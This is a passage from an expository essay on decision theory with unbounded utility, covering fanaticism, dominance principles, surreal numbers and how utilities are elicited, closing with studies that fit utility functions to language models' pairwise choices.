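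Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that it is difficult to avoid such refusals without accepting something equally strange. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, sets out their argument. The planner starts with some number of lives for certain, and can trade this for a slightly smaller chance of a much larger number. Then comes another trade of the same kind, and another. If each trade multiplies the chance of success by 0.999, the chance falls below one in a million after 13,809 trades. The planner has three options:

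- Timidity. At some point, the planner refuses a slightly smaller chance of success, however many more lives it would bring.
- Recklessness. The planner makes every trade, and so prefers a minuscule chance of an enormous population to the lives that were certain at the start.
- Intransitivity. The planner likes each trade but doesn't prefer the last gamble to the first.

An agent with capped utility is timid. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*) objects that such an agent's judgements can be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability and can depend on distant events the agent does not affect.

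Beckstead and Thomas give an example of the second problem. The capped planner can choose a 50% chance of creating a trillion lives or a separate 1% chance of creating ten billion. The first is worth about 0.5 and the second about 0.01, so it prefers the first. Suppose, however, that a distant galaxy will contain ten billion lives in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed. Counting everyone, the first option gives a 50% chance of 1.01 trillion lives, still worth about 0.5. The second gives a 51% chance of ten billion, worth about 0.51. The planner now prefers the second option because of lives in a galaxy it can't influence.

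A defender of capped utility can reply by capping the utility of the near and distant parts of the world separately and adding the two. Distant lives then make no difference to choices that affect only nearby ones. However, once the utility of the distant part is close to its cap, no number of extra happy lives there can compensate for a large loss nearby, so the value of a life depends on where it is lived.

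Another reply is to choose the utility function more carefully. Russell considers giving n happy lives a utility of −2^(−n), which rises from −1 towards 0 as n grows. Adding b distant people multiplies every utility by 2^(−b), which leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. But if miserable lives count as negative values of n, ten of them have a utility of −1,024 and twenty have −1,048,576. Utility then has no lower bound, so a tiny chance of enough misery can outweigh any fixed loss.

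*Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) argues against capping utility with a case from Vann McGee. A fair coin decides between two worlds. In the first, one person lives a happy life. In the second, so many people live happily that utility is almost at its cap, and 99 times as many die in infancy. We can either give the solitary person an extra chocolate bar if the first world comes about, or save all the babies if the second does. If the happy population is large enough, an agent with capped utility chooses the chocolate bar. Raising the cap only raises the population required. Goodsell finds this conclusion ridiculous, and serious enough to make the complications of unbounded utility look more palatable.

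### Refusing to rank some gambles

An agent can keep unbounded utilities by ranking only gambles with finite expectations. For example, a benefit that lasts for 100 periods on average is better than one that lasts for 90, even if neither has a maximum duration. *Utility need not be bounded* extends this slightly by counting the St. Petersburg gamble as infinitely good, but then Sempere's two gambles are both infinitely good, and neither ranks above the other.

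It isn't enough to require that the sum of probabilities times utilities converges. The Pasadena game, introduced by Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, yields 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, −4 with probability 1/16, and so on. The contributions to the expectation are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

which add up to about 0.69 in this order. But the positive terms alone sum to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so by rearranging them we can get any total we like. The gamble itself does not specify an order. A rule that admits only well-behaved gambles has to exclude this one.

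Richard Jeffrey defended such exclusions by arguing that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is lying, since no bank could cover the prizes. Goodsell replies that an unreliable offer can still have infinite expected utility. Suppose the chance that the bank pays a prize of 2^n is only 1/n. The expected utility is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. If the chance were 1/n², the expected utility would be about 1.64. So the defence works only if distrust grows fast enough with the size of the prize, and Jeffrey gave no reason to think that it does.

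Goodsell also compares the number of happy lives with the total mass of gold that will ever exist. It would be rash to conclude from decision theory alone that the mass of gold has a finite expected value, and he thinks the same is true of the number of happy lives.

*Utility need not be bounded* is stricter and places some offers outside the scope of utility theory, because there is no end to questions of the form "but what if?" In a commenter's example, a stranger who claims to be God offers a wild version of the game for $1,000. An agent that receives such an offer still has to decide whether to pay.

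### Ignoring small probabilities

A third proposal is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. With a threshold of one in a million, only the first nineteen prizes of the St. Petersburg game count, because the twentieth has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. Each contributes 1 to the expected value, so the game is worth 19. Doubling all the later prizes would not change this.

This breaks dominance even for gambles with two possible outcomes. Suppose the planner values lives linearly above the threshold and compares two options:

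- Option A gives a 1.5-in-a-million chance of ten million lives. It is worth 15.
- Option B gives one life for certain. It is worth 1.

The planner prefers A. Now suppose the chosen option takes effect only if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing happens on tails. The chance that A succeeds falls to 0.75 in a million, which the planner ignores, so it values A at 0 and B at 0.5. It now prefers B, although A is better given heads and just as good given tails. If the coin lands heads, the planner will want to switch to A, and would even pay to do so.

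Defenders can shrink small probabilities instead of deleting them, for example by treating them as infinitesimal. An improvement in a very unlikely case would then break a tie. But the coin flip would still reverse the planner's preference, because an infinitesimal chance of ten million lives is worth less than half a life.

Frank Hong and Martin Smith defend a related view, on which everything an agent knows has probability 1 and the agent knows some limit on the utility its options could yield. If an agent knows that a coin won't land heads 100 times in a row, that outcome has a probability of exactly zero, so disregarding it doesn't violate dominance. Goodsell objects that someone who knows this in advance still becomes more certain of it after seeing the third toss land tails.

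He also asks where a fairly thrown dart will land on a dartboard. If it is certain to hit one of finitely many points, an agent should bet everything on its hitting one of them, even if the prize is only a chocolate bar, which seems absurd. Otherwise, infinitely many separate regions must each have a positive probability of being hit. A gamble could then pay 1/p when the dart hits a region of probability p. Each region would add 1 to the expected value, so the total would be infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game. Hong and Smith would have to show that nobody could ever face such a gamble.

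### Comparing options by their expected difference

We can sometimes compare two options without giving either a value. Mark Colyvan proposed subtracting one option's utility from the other's in each state and then taking the expected value of the differences. If one gamble is the St. Petersburg game and another always pays one unit less on the same coin flips, the expected difference is 1, so the St. Petersburg game is better, even though both have infinite expected utility.

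However, the answer can depend on which coin flips decide the prizes. Russell gives an example with one extra coin, based on a result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. W's prize doesn't depend on the extra coin. X pays 1 if the extra coin lands heads and one less than double W's prize if it lands tails. Y has the same two payoffs, but with heads and tails swapped.

| Extra coin | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | Tails |
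|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First heads in W's game | flip 1 | flip 2 | flip 3 | flip 1 | flip 2 | flip 3 |
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X pays 1 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. It has the same distribution as a gamble that always pays one less than W. But the differences between W and X are 1, 3, 7 and so on if the extra coin lands heads, and −1, −3, −7 and so on if it lands tails. The expected gains and losses are both infinite, so the rule can't rank W and X. For the same reason, it can't determine whether ticket B plus $50 is better than ticket A for Lin, the ticket owner in Russell and Isaacs's story.

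Repairing the rule by making it depend only on the probabilities of the payoffs leads to a contradiction if adding the same gamble to both sides never changes a comparison. W would be better than both X and Y, so two copies of W would be better than X and Y together. But X and Y together pay exactly as much as two copies of W, whatever happens.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane concluded that gambles giving the same outcomes with the same probabilities need not be equally good. Russell considers this untenable for gambles over how many people live, because it would then matter morally which sequence of fair coin flips decides the number. Goodsell finds that allowing gambles to be added and subtracted would unify a good deal of decision theory, but thinks this probably doesn't justify accepting that such gambles can differ in value.

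The example also weakens Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. Their argument assumes that a distant gamble never affects which nearby option is better. The table shows that this is false in general if gambles with the same probabilities are equally good and only the number of lives matters. They could restrict the assumption to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted assumption is consistent and is all they need, but Russell leaves open whether it is true, since the usual reasons for believing it support the unrestricted one just as well.

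### Stochastic dominance

One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance for some level. The principle that we should prefer the dominant gamble combines the idea that gambles with the same probabilities are equally good with the idea that an option is better if it turns out better in every state. It ranks Sempere's gambles correctly without requiring expectations. But it seems far too weak, since it can't rank one life for certain against a coin flip between three lives and none. The certain option gives a better chance of at least one life, but the coin flip gives a better chance of three.

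Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) shows that, when the agent is also uncertain about the rest of the world, the principle is stronger than it appears. An option's overall payoff is its own payoff plus a background payoff that is independent of the choice. Suppose that the background payoff is most likely to be 0, and that each whole unit further from 0, in either direction, is 10% less likely than the last. The agent now compares the same two options by their overall payoffs.

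- The total is −10 or worse with probability 16.5% if the agent takes the certain life, and 15.9% if it takes the coin flip.
- The total is 10 or better with probability 20.4% if the agent takes the certain life, and 21.8% if it takes the coin flip.

The coin flip does at least as well at every other level too, so it now stochastically dominates the certain life. The background spreads out both options' results so that they overlap, and the coin flip's higher expected value then decides the comparison. A normally distributed background would not work, because its probabilities fall off faster and faster, and in the far left tail the risk of getting nothing from the coin flip would outweigh everything else.

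Tarsney's first result is that any option with a higher expected value dominates its rival if there is enough background uncertainty of the right kind. His second is that dominance is harder to achieve when the higher expected value depends on a tiny chance of a vast payoff. Suppose we replace the coin flip with a one-in-a-million chance of saving some enormous number of lives. The total is then −10 or worse with a probability of about 18.4%, compared with 16.5% for the option that saves one life for certain. A larger prize can barely reduce the 18.4%, because the agent almost never wins. For the long shot to dominate, the background probability would have to fall by less than a millionth with each further unit, so the background would have to spread over about a million lives or more.

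Tarsney therefore recovers much of ordinary expected-value reasoning without requiring the agent to accept every long shot. He argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world must be very uncertain about the background. Where the line falls between required and optional gambles depends on that uncertainty, so two agents with the same values and options can face different requirements. He regards the long shots on the far side of the line as optional, neither better nor worse than the safe alternative. Russell describes this as a half-hearted rejection of them.

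The definition of stochastic dominance also needs repair if some outcomes are infinitely good or can't be compared. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell imagines a writer who wants good coffee and a quiet café, and can't rank one above the other. The first café has a 2/3 chance of both and a 1/3 chance of being closed, which would ruin the day. The second has a 1/3 chance of both, a 1/3 chance of only good coffee and a 1/3 chance of only quiet. For every possible outcome, the first café gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, so the usual definition favours it. But the second seems better because the writer is certain to get good coffee, quiet or both.

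Russell repairs the definition by comparing the gambles' chances of meeting each standard that is closed upwards, meaning that any outcome at least as good as one that meets the standard also meets it. An example is "good coffee or quiet, or both". The first café meets this standard with probability 2/3 and the second with certainty, so the first no longer dominates. Russell also constructs a case with infinitely many circles of Heaven and Hell in which the old definition fails to favour a guarantee of Heaven over a guarantee of Hell. With ordinary real-valued utilities, the old and new definitions agree.

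### Tiny chances and further information

Wilkinson objects that views like Tarsney's can lead an agent to prefer a risky option while knowing that further research would remove this preference, whatever the result. Suppose the agent is uncertain how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, and this background uncertainty makes a risky option dominate a safe one that would otherwise be no worse. If research settled how well those people lived, the background value would become a fixed number, the same for both options, and the risky option would no longer be better.

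Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism, another name for utility that is unbounded above. His argument relies on stochastic dominance and a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one option is not better than another whatever the answer to a question, it is not better overall.

Russell proves that these two premises imply that fanaticism is false. If fanaticism is true, there are gambles like Lin's two tickets. Ticket B plus $50 stochastically dominates ticket A, so B plus $50 is better. But given any particular result for ticket B, B plus $50 is not better than ticket A, so by Negative Reflection it is not better overall.

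A fanatic could reject Negative Reflection for other reasons. Suppose someone can't rank a hike against a show, even if the hike comes with a free sticker. One option yields the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. The other yields the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first option stochastically dominates the second, so it seems obviously better. But it is not better given either result of the coin, so Negative Reflection implies that it is not better overall.

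However, the first half of Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure-Thing Principle, which covers options that are at least as good given each event, avoids this problem and still excludes fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance. The argument for it is that an agent should be able to follow the better-informed judgement. If taking a gamble would be at least as good as leaving it whatever the agent learned, then planning to take the gamble only if the information supports it amounts to taking it, and it would be odd for this plan to be worse than leaving the gamble.

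A fanatic can accept the principle if it is limited to finitely many answers. Russell shows that this finite version implies unbounded utility in at least one direction, given some further conditions and the assumption that a known distant population makes no difference. The finite version therefore helps to support fanaticism, although the unrestricted version counts against it. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks every consistent position is very strange.

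### Dropping only the infinite principle

Goodsell accepts unbounded utility and rejects the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. He presents his theory, Decision Theory Unbound, in a chapter of *Unbounded Utility* and in a journal article, *Decision theory unbound* (2024). The theory keeps stochastic dominance, the finite Sure-Thing Principle and the requirement that any two gambles are comparable. Goodsell proves that the remaining axioms are consistent.

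The theory ranks a St. Petersburg game with one unit added to every prize above the original game. It also treats two St. Petersburg games as equally good if they differ only in which coin flips they use. The axioms require gambles like the Pasadena game to have a place in the ranking, but they can leave open what that place is. They don't even imply that a gamble with infinitely many prizes and a finite expectation is worth that expectation, because the natural argument for this would use the infinite principle that Goodsell rejects.

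He considers adding symmetry principles, such as requiring that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when we double every utility in both. These principles determine some further comparisons, and he calls some of the resulting values fairly shocking.

Russell cites a proof by Luc Lauwers that, if utilities are unbounded real numbers, nobody can explicitly construct a complete ranking of all gambles that obeys an independence axiom. Proving that such rankings exist requires the axiom of choice. So an agent could satisfy Goodsell's theory in principle, but no designer could write down a complete ranking for it to follow. A supporter of the theory must still accept that an agent like Lin can reasonably pay to avoid information, at least when the information has infinitely many possible results.

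### Surreal numbers

The rules above mostly concern finite utilities with no cap. If some outcomes are infinitely good, a different number system can help. In *Surreal Decisions*, Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio use John Conway's surreal numbers, which include all the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitesimal ones. The infinite number ω is larger than every integer, but ω − 1 is smaller than ω, and ω/2 is smaller still. Surreal numbers can therefore distinguish the three coin flips that ordinary infinite arithmetic treats as equal, which give an infinite prize on heads and 0, 10,000 or −10,000 on tails.

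If the infinite prize has utility ω, the coin flips are worth ω/2, ω/2 + 5,000 and ω/2 − 5,000, so they rank as dominance requires. A fair coin flip between ω and −ω is worth 0. If the chance of ω is 0.9 instead, the gamble is worth 0.8ω, whereas ordinary arithmetic gives the undefined ∞ − ∞.

Chen and Rubio prove a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in which both utilities and probabilities can be surreal. This lets them keep a form of Continuity. For example, an outcome with utility 1 is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a 1/ω chance of a prize with utility ω, and utility 0 otherwise. They defend infinitesimal probabilities with the example of Blaise, who owns a ticket to salvation and would not sell it at any price. After seeing a lot of evidence that the ticket is fake, he would sell it for a finite sum but would not give it away. If salvation is still infinitely good,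 his confidence in the ticket must be infinitesimal.

The theory also answers an old objection to Pascal's wager, which is that flipping a coin to decide whether to pursue eternal bliss is as good as pursuing it directly. That is true in ordinary infinite arithmetic, but in surreal arithmetic the coin flip is worth half as much. Chen and Rubio don't think this makes the wager compelling, because the best choice among rival religions still depends on how probable the agent thinks each one is.

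They restrict the theory to finitely many states of the world, so it doesn't assign a value to the St. Petersburg gamble. They hope to extend it, but that would require a suitable theory of infinite sums of surreal numbers. Even then, Christiano's contradiction would remain, because his proof doesn't depend on any number system. A gamble better than itself would need a value greater than itself, and no ordered number system contains such a number.

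A larger number system creates new versions of the problem. If there are outcomes with utilities 1, ω, ω² and so on, a coin flip between 0 and any outcome after the first is better than getting the previous outcome for certain. Christiano's proof requires nothing more of the prizes. Like an agent with real-valued utilities, an agent with surreal utilities must therefore rule out such endless sequences, refuse to rank some infinite gambles, or give up dominance over infinitely many cases.

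## How much of an unbounded or infinite utility can choices reveal?

The decision rules in the last section take the agent's utilities as given. Someone who wants an AI system to act on a person's values must first infer that person's utilities from their choices, stated preferences or prices. Decision theorists call this elicitation. It can show that one outcome is worth at least a thousand or a million times as much as another, but no finite number of choices can show that utility has no cap or that an outcome is infinitely good.

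### The standard gamble

The example of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam measured an outcome that lay between two reference points. To measure an outcome Z that is better than both reference points, the questioner makes Z the prize:

1. Choose two reference outcomes, such as getting nothing and getting some modest benefit B. Set u(nothing) = 0 and u(B) = 1.
2. Offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields Z with probability p and nothing otherwise.
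3. Vary p until the person finds the two options equally attractive.
4. The expected utilities are then equal, so 1 = p × u(Z), and u(Z) = 1/p.

If the person is indifferent at p = 0.001, Z has a utility of 1,000. An answer of 0.002 would halve this to 500, and the person may not know which answer is more accurate. The same small error hardly matters when Z is only slightly better than B.

| True utility of Z | Correct answer | Estimate if the answer is 0.001 too high | Estimate if the answer is 0.001 too low |
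|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.996 | 2.004 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 90.9 | 111.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 | infinite |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 999 | infinite |

Someone whose answers are always 0.001 too high will seem to have a utility function capped at 1,000. Someone whose answers are 0.001 too low will seem to regard everything worth 1,000 or more as infinitely good.

People also tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. If someone weighs a 0.001 chance as though it were 0.005, then indifference at 0.001 means that Z has a utility of 200 rather than 1,000. The questioner can avoid small probabilities by working up in stages, first finding an outcome C such that a 50% chance of C is as good as B, then an outcome D such that a 50% chance of D is as good as C, and so on. Each outcome has twice the utility of the last, so the twentieth has a utility of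 about a million. However, if the person weighs a 50% chance as though it were 40%, each outcome actually has 2.5 times the utility of the last, and the twentieth has a utility of about 91 million.

### Outcomes with no indifference point

Lehmann's patient would accept the operation at any probability of success above zero, so step 3 never ends. The patient accepts at one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion. These answers show that the patient values a long life more than a billion times as much as the few weeks at stake, but not that the patient values it infinitely more, because someone who valued it a trillion times as much would have given the same answers.

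If someone who answers consistently refuses the operation even once, say at one in a billion, they do not consider the long life infinitely better. Choices can therefore refute the claim that a particular outcome is infinitely good, but they can't confirm it.

A finite number of choices can neither confirm nor refute the claim that a person's utility is unbounded. If the person accepts a one-in-a-million chance of some outcome in place of B, any cap on their utility must be above a million times the utility of B, but there could still be a cap. If they refuse, that outcome was not good enough, but they might still accept the same chance of a better one.

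### Why a capped function always fits

If an uncapped utility function explains a finite number of choices between gambles with finitely many prizes, a capped one can explain them equally well, as with the happy-life planner's answers about populations of up to 1,000. The choices involve only finitely many outcomes, so one of these has the highest utility, M. We can keep the function as it is up to M and let it level off above M, approaching M + 1 without reaching it. Better outcomes still have higher utilities, and every outcome in the recorded choices keeps its original utility. The same argument shows that we can also give the function a lower limit.

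Capped and uncapped utility functions can differ even over ordinary sums of money. Suppose someone says that $10 for certain is exactly as good as a 60% chance of $20. One function that fits this answer gives $x a utility of x^0.737, which has no cap. Another gives it a utility of 1 − (2/3)^(x/10), which never reaches 1. Under the first function, a 1% chance of about $5,200 is as good as $10 for certain. Under the second, no prize is large enough to make a 1% chance that good, because $10 has a utility of 1/3 and a 1% chance of any prize is worth less than 0.01. If the person says the prize would have to be $5,200, we can reject the second function but not every capped function, because one that levels off later would fit both answers.

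Researchers who study choices about money have mostly fitted power or logarithmic utility functions. A power function has no upper bound if its exponent is positive, but has one if its exponent is negative (with the sign reversed so that more money is still better). The logarithm is the boundary case between the two. A researcher who estimates the exponent from gambles over modest sums therefore also decides, perhaps unintentionally, whether a large enough fortune could justify any risk.

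Finite data can't establish infinite utilities either. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Maggie cares about the chance of going to the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. Suppose every question offers her two gambles whose chances of the aquarium are either equal or at least 0.001 apart. We can then give the aquarium a utility of 1, the park 1/2,000 and staying at home 0. The park can never contribute more than 0.0005 to the difference in expected utility between two gambles, so it still matters only when the chances of the aquarium are equal. This function predicts all her answers without treating anything as infinitely good. Her answer to a question with a smaller gap between the chances could refute it, but a function with a smaller utility for the park would then fit all her answers.

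The person can also tell the questioner that every additional happy life is equally valuable. That implies an uncapped utility function, but the evidence for it is a general principle the person stated rather than a choice they made. Someone who sincerely endorses the principle might still refuse to give up 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-million chance of ten billion. A designer would then have to decide whether the principle or the refusal better represents the person's values.

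### Fair prices

A questioner can ask an agent for a price instead of a probability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on this idea. An agent's fair price for a gamble is an amount at which it would buy or sell any multiple of the gamble. The theory measures payoffs in utility and assumes that the agent will accept any finite combination of trades that it considers fair.

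This assumption constrains the prices. Suppose an agent's fair price is 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if a coin lands heads and 0.40 for a bet that pays 1 if it lands tails. We can buy both bets from the agent for 0.90 and collect 1 however the coin lands, so the agent is certain to lose 0.10. De Finetti called prices coherent if no finite combination of trades guarantees the agent a loss of at least some fixed amount. If prices are coherent, the price of two gambles together must equal the sum of their separate prices.

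The St. Petersburg gamble, Z, has no fair price, because the price would have to exceed every number. An agent can still say whether it would swap Z for another gamble. The result of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) behind Russell's table of W, X and Y also applies to such swaps, as a version with Z and a separate fair coin shows.

- X1 pays twice as much as Z if the coin lands heads, and 2 if it lands tails.
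- X2 pays 2 if the coin lands heads, and twice as much as Z if it lands tails.

X1 pays 2 if the coin lands tails, which has probability 1/2. It pays 4 if the coin lands heads and Z pays 2, which has probability 1/4. It pays 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. X1 therefore has the same payoffs as Z with the same probabilities, and so does X2. But one of X1 and X2 always pays 2 while the other pays twice as much as Z, so together they always pay exactly 2 more than two copies of Z.

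Suppose the agent is indifferent between Z, X1 and X2 because they offer the same payoffs at the same odds. It should then consider it fair to swap one copy of Z for X1 and another copy of Z for X2. The two swaps together give it 2 for certain, so it would have to be indifferent between gaining 2 and gaining nothing.

This argument relies on assumptions about trading that Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *When No Price Is Right*, set out explicitly:

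- Only the net change matters. If two swaps would change the agent's payoffs by the same amount in every state, it accepts both or neither.
- Acceptable trades remain acceptable when the agent combines finitely many of them.
- A gain in every state is better than nothing.

An agent that satisfies all three can't be indifferent between Z, X1 and X2. Its preferences must depend on which states the payoffs occur in, not just on the payoffs' utilities and probabilities.

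The second assumption is the easiest to dispute. A person who is averse to losing money can reasonably accept either of two bets but refuse to take both. De Finetti's theory rules this out by measuring payoffs in utility. That seems natural for the happy-life planner, who values two populations together at the sum of their separate values. Goodsell would instead keep the indifference and deny that fair trades always add up. If he is wrong, a questionnaire that describes gambles only by their payoffs and odds will miss some of the agent's preferences, because Z and X1 have the same payoffs and odds.

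### Values for gambles without a price

Schervish and colleagues identify two ways for a gamble to lack a fair price. It can be worth more than every ordinary number, like Z, or it can differ in value from another gamble by less than every positive number. They illustrate the second with an "almost-fair" coin. The agent would rather bet on heads than on tails at equal stakes, but prefers tails if tails pays even slightly more. Let h be the price of a bet that pays 1 on heads, and t the price of a bet that pays 1 on tails. Then h must be greater than t but less than 1.001 × t, less than 1.000001 × t, and so on, and no ordinary numbers satisfy all these conditions.

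Nonstandard numbers do satisfy them. We can give heads a probability of 1/2 plus an infinitesimal, and give Z an infinite value. Schervish and colleagues prove that such a representation exists for any agent whose trades satisfy their basic assumptions. The value of a combination of gambles is the sum of their values, just as with fair prices. If half of Z's value comes from the cases where the separate coin lands heads, X1 and X2 are each worth one unit more than Z. But the assumptions don't require an even split, so the agent could also value X1 the same as Z and X2 at two units more than Z.

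The proof assigns values to gambles one at a time. If the next gamble is better than everything that already has a value, and no number in the current system is large enough, we add a larger number. If the gamble falls into a gap in the system, we add a number inside the gap. The agent never has to think about nonstandard numbers, because it states its preferences entirely in trades that involve ordinary ones. For the same reason, its preferences don't determine the infinite values. If the only gambles are Z, fixed sums and combinations of these, we can give Z any infinite value without changing any preference.

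The representation can also contain preferences that the agent never expressed. Schervish and colleagues allow for an agent that consults several experts and trades only when they all approve. This agent has no preference between some pairs of gambles, but the proof still assigns a number to every gamble and so ranks them all. The ranking is consistent with every trade the agent would make, but is otherwise arbitrary.

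Another of their examples shows that we may learn nothing about an agent's price for an uncapped gamble from its prices for capped ones. The agent bets on which positive whole number will come up. If a bet's payoffs have an upper and a lower limit, the agent's price is the average of the bet's payoffs on the numbers from 1 to 10, whatever the payoffs on larger numbers. But the agent's price is 2 for a bet that pays the number itself if it is above 10, and nothing otherwise. Capping the payoff at any level, even a trillion, lowers the price to 0.

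These prices are coherent in de Finetti's sense. Someone who asked only about capped bets would conclude that the agent assigns zero probability to numbers above 10, and would predict that it pays nothing for the uncapped bet. A rule that the price of an uncapped gamble must be the limit of the prices of its capped versions would prevent this. But Schervish and colleagues do not make this additional assumption about infinite gambles, which is similar to countable dominance. They assume only that probabilities add up over finitely many events, because infinite sums of nonstandard numbers often have no value.

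### Separating utility from probability

The same trades can also fit different combinations of probabilities and utilities. Suppose next year will be either calm or turbulent, and a euro will be worth $1 in a calm year and $2 in a turbulent one. Suppose also that a trader would pay the same amount today for a dollar payable only in a calm year as for one payable only in a turbulent year. If we assume that dollars are equally valuable in both cases, each kind of year has a probability of 1/2. But the trader would then pay twice as much for a euro payable only in a turbulent year as for one payable only in a calm year. If we instead assume that euros are equally valuable in both cases, the turbulent year has a probability of 2/3.

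Both descriptions predict the same trades. The unit we choose to treat as constant determines which probabilities we infer, and the utility of everything else then depends on the state. Schervish and colleagues show that, once we have chosen a unit, each of their nonstandard values is also an expected value of a utility that can vary from state to state.

In the example with whole numbers, the probability of getting a number above 10 depends on our choice of unit. If we measure value in fixed sums, the probability is zero. If our unit is instead a bet that pays whatever number comes up, the probability is 4/15, because the agent values this bet at 7.5, with 5.5 coming from the numbers up to 10 and 2 from the larger ones. We can't tell from the agent's trades whether it ignores large numbers except when the payoffs are unbounded, or takes them seriously but cares less about fixed sums when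 a large number comes up.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) prove in *State-dependent utilities* that a questioner can identify a unique state-dependent utility function by asking about a new kind of hypothetical act, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. In the currency example, the trader would imagine a random device with known odds that decides both whether the year is calm or turbulent and what the trader receives. This fixes the probabilities, so the trader's answers reveal how much each prize is worth in each state. However, nobody faces such choices, so the questioner must rely on what the trader claims to prefer.

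### Eliciting the preferences of language models

Researchers now use similar methods to study the preferences of AI systems themselves. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 large language models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) and required each model to answer "A" or "B" when asked which state of the world it would prefer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked in both orders and combined the results into a probability of choosing each outcome over the other.

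They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean. Outcome x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. The further apart they are, the more consistent its choices become. Developers fit reward models to human comparisons in much the same way.

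Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. The researchers also asked the models for their preferences about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

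This is evidence that a single utility function describes many of the models' answers, but not about whether that function has a cap. A list of 500 outcomes has a best and a worst member, so a capped function always fits. Comparisons between outcomes that involve no risk reveal even less than the standard gamble does. Suppose n happy lives have a utility of either n or 1 − 1/2^n. More lives are better under both functions, so the two would agree about every such comparison even if the list were infinite, although only the first is unbounded.

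The Thurstonian model infers the sizes of the gaps between utilities from how often the language model's answers vary. Suppose the two variances in the formula add up to 1. The language model then chooses the outcome with the higher mean 97.7% of the time if the means are 2 apart, and 99.997% of the time if they are 4 apart. With a few dozen answers per pair, a gap of 4 looks the same as a gap of 400. The researchers can estimate a large gap only by finding outcomes in between that the language model sometimes ranks inconsistently. If the language model always prefers everything in one category to everything in another, its answers fit an infinite gap and a large finite one equally well.

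The gambles provide better evidence because they compare the sizes of utilities directly. But to learn anything about a cap on utility, the researchers would have to offer enormous prizes at tiny probabilities, where small errors in the standard gamble have the largest effects.

### From finite lists to infinite curves

Mazeika and colleagues also asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country. They fitted the curve

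u(N) = a × ln(N) + b

to each good, with N the quantity and a and b constants, and report that it often fits very well. If a is positive, the curve has no cap. But the researchers chose this formula before fitting it, so the data did not show that the utilities are unbounded.

A capped curve could fit almost as well. The function (1 − N^(−0.01))/0.01 never exceeds 100 but stays within 4% of ln(N) for quantities from 1 to 1,000. The logarithm also grows so slowly that removing the cap makes little practical difference. If we set the utility of one life to zero, eight billion lives are worth only about 21 times as much as three. An agent with logarithmic utility would need an astronomically large prize before it accepted a one-in-a-million chance of winning it.

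The researchers used the curves to calculate exchange rates between goods. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. When fitted utility grows slowly with quantity, even a weak preference can produce a ratio this large. Suppose that multiplying the number of lives by ten raises the fitted utility by 0.25 in every country, and that lives in one country have a utility 0.25 higher than the same number in another. Then the exchange rate is ten to one. But if the variances again add up to 1, the model would choose the favoured country only about 60% of the time when the number of lives was equal.

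Their results on delayed rewards raise the same problem about extrapolation. They offered the models $1,000 now or a different amount after a delay of between 1 and 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, in which a reward t months away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. An exponential curve, like the g^t that designers use in reinforcement learning, fitted poorly. If the hyperbolic curve continued indefinitely, its weights would add up to infinity, and a dollar a month forever would be infinitely valuable, whereas exponential discounting would make the total finite. But the choices cover only five years, so a curve that is hyperbolic for 60 months and exponential afterwards would fit them equally well.

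### Do the answers reflect stable preferences?

Later results cast doubt on whether forced choices reveal preferences at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used two rating scales to test how GPT-4o values lives in different countries. With a four-point scale that had no neutral option, a hierarchy of countries appeared, as it had for Mazeika and colleagues. With a five-point scale that had a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally.

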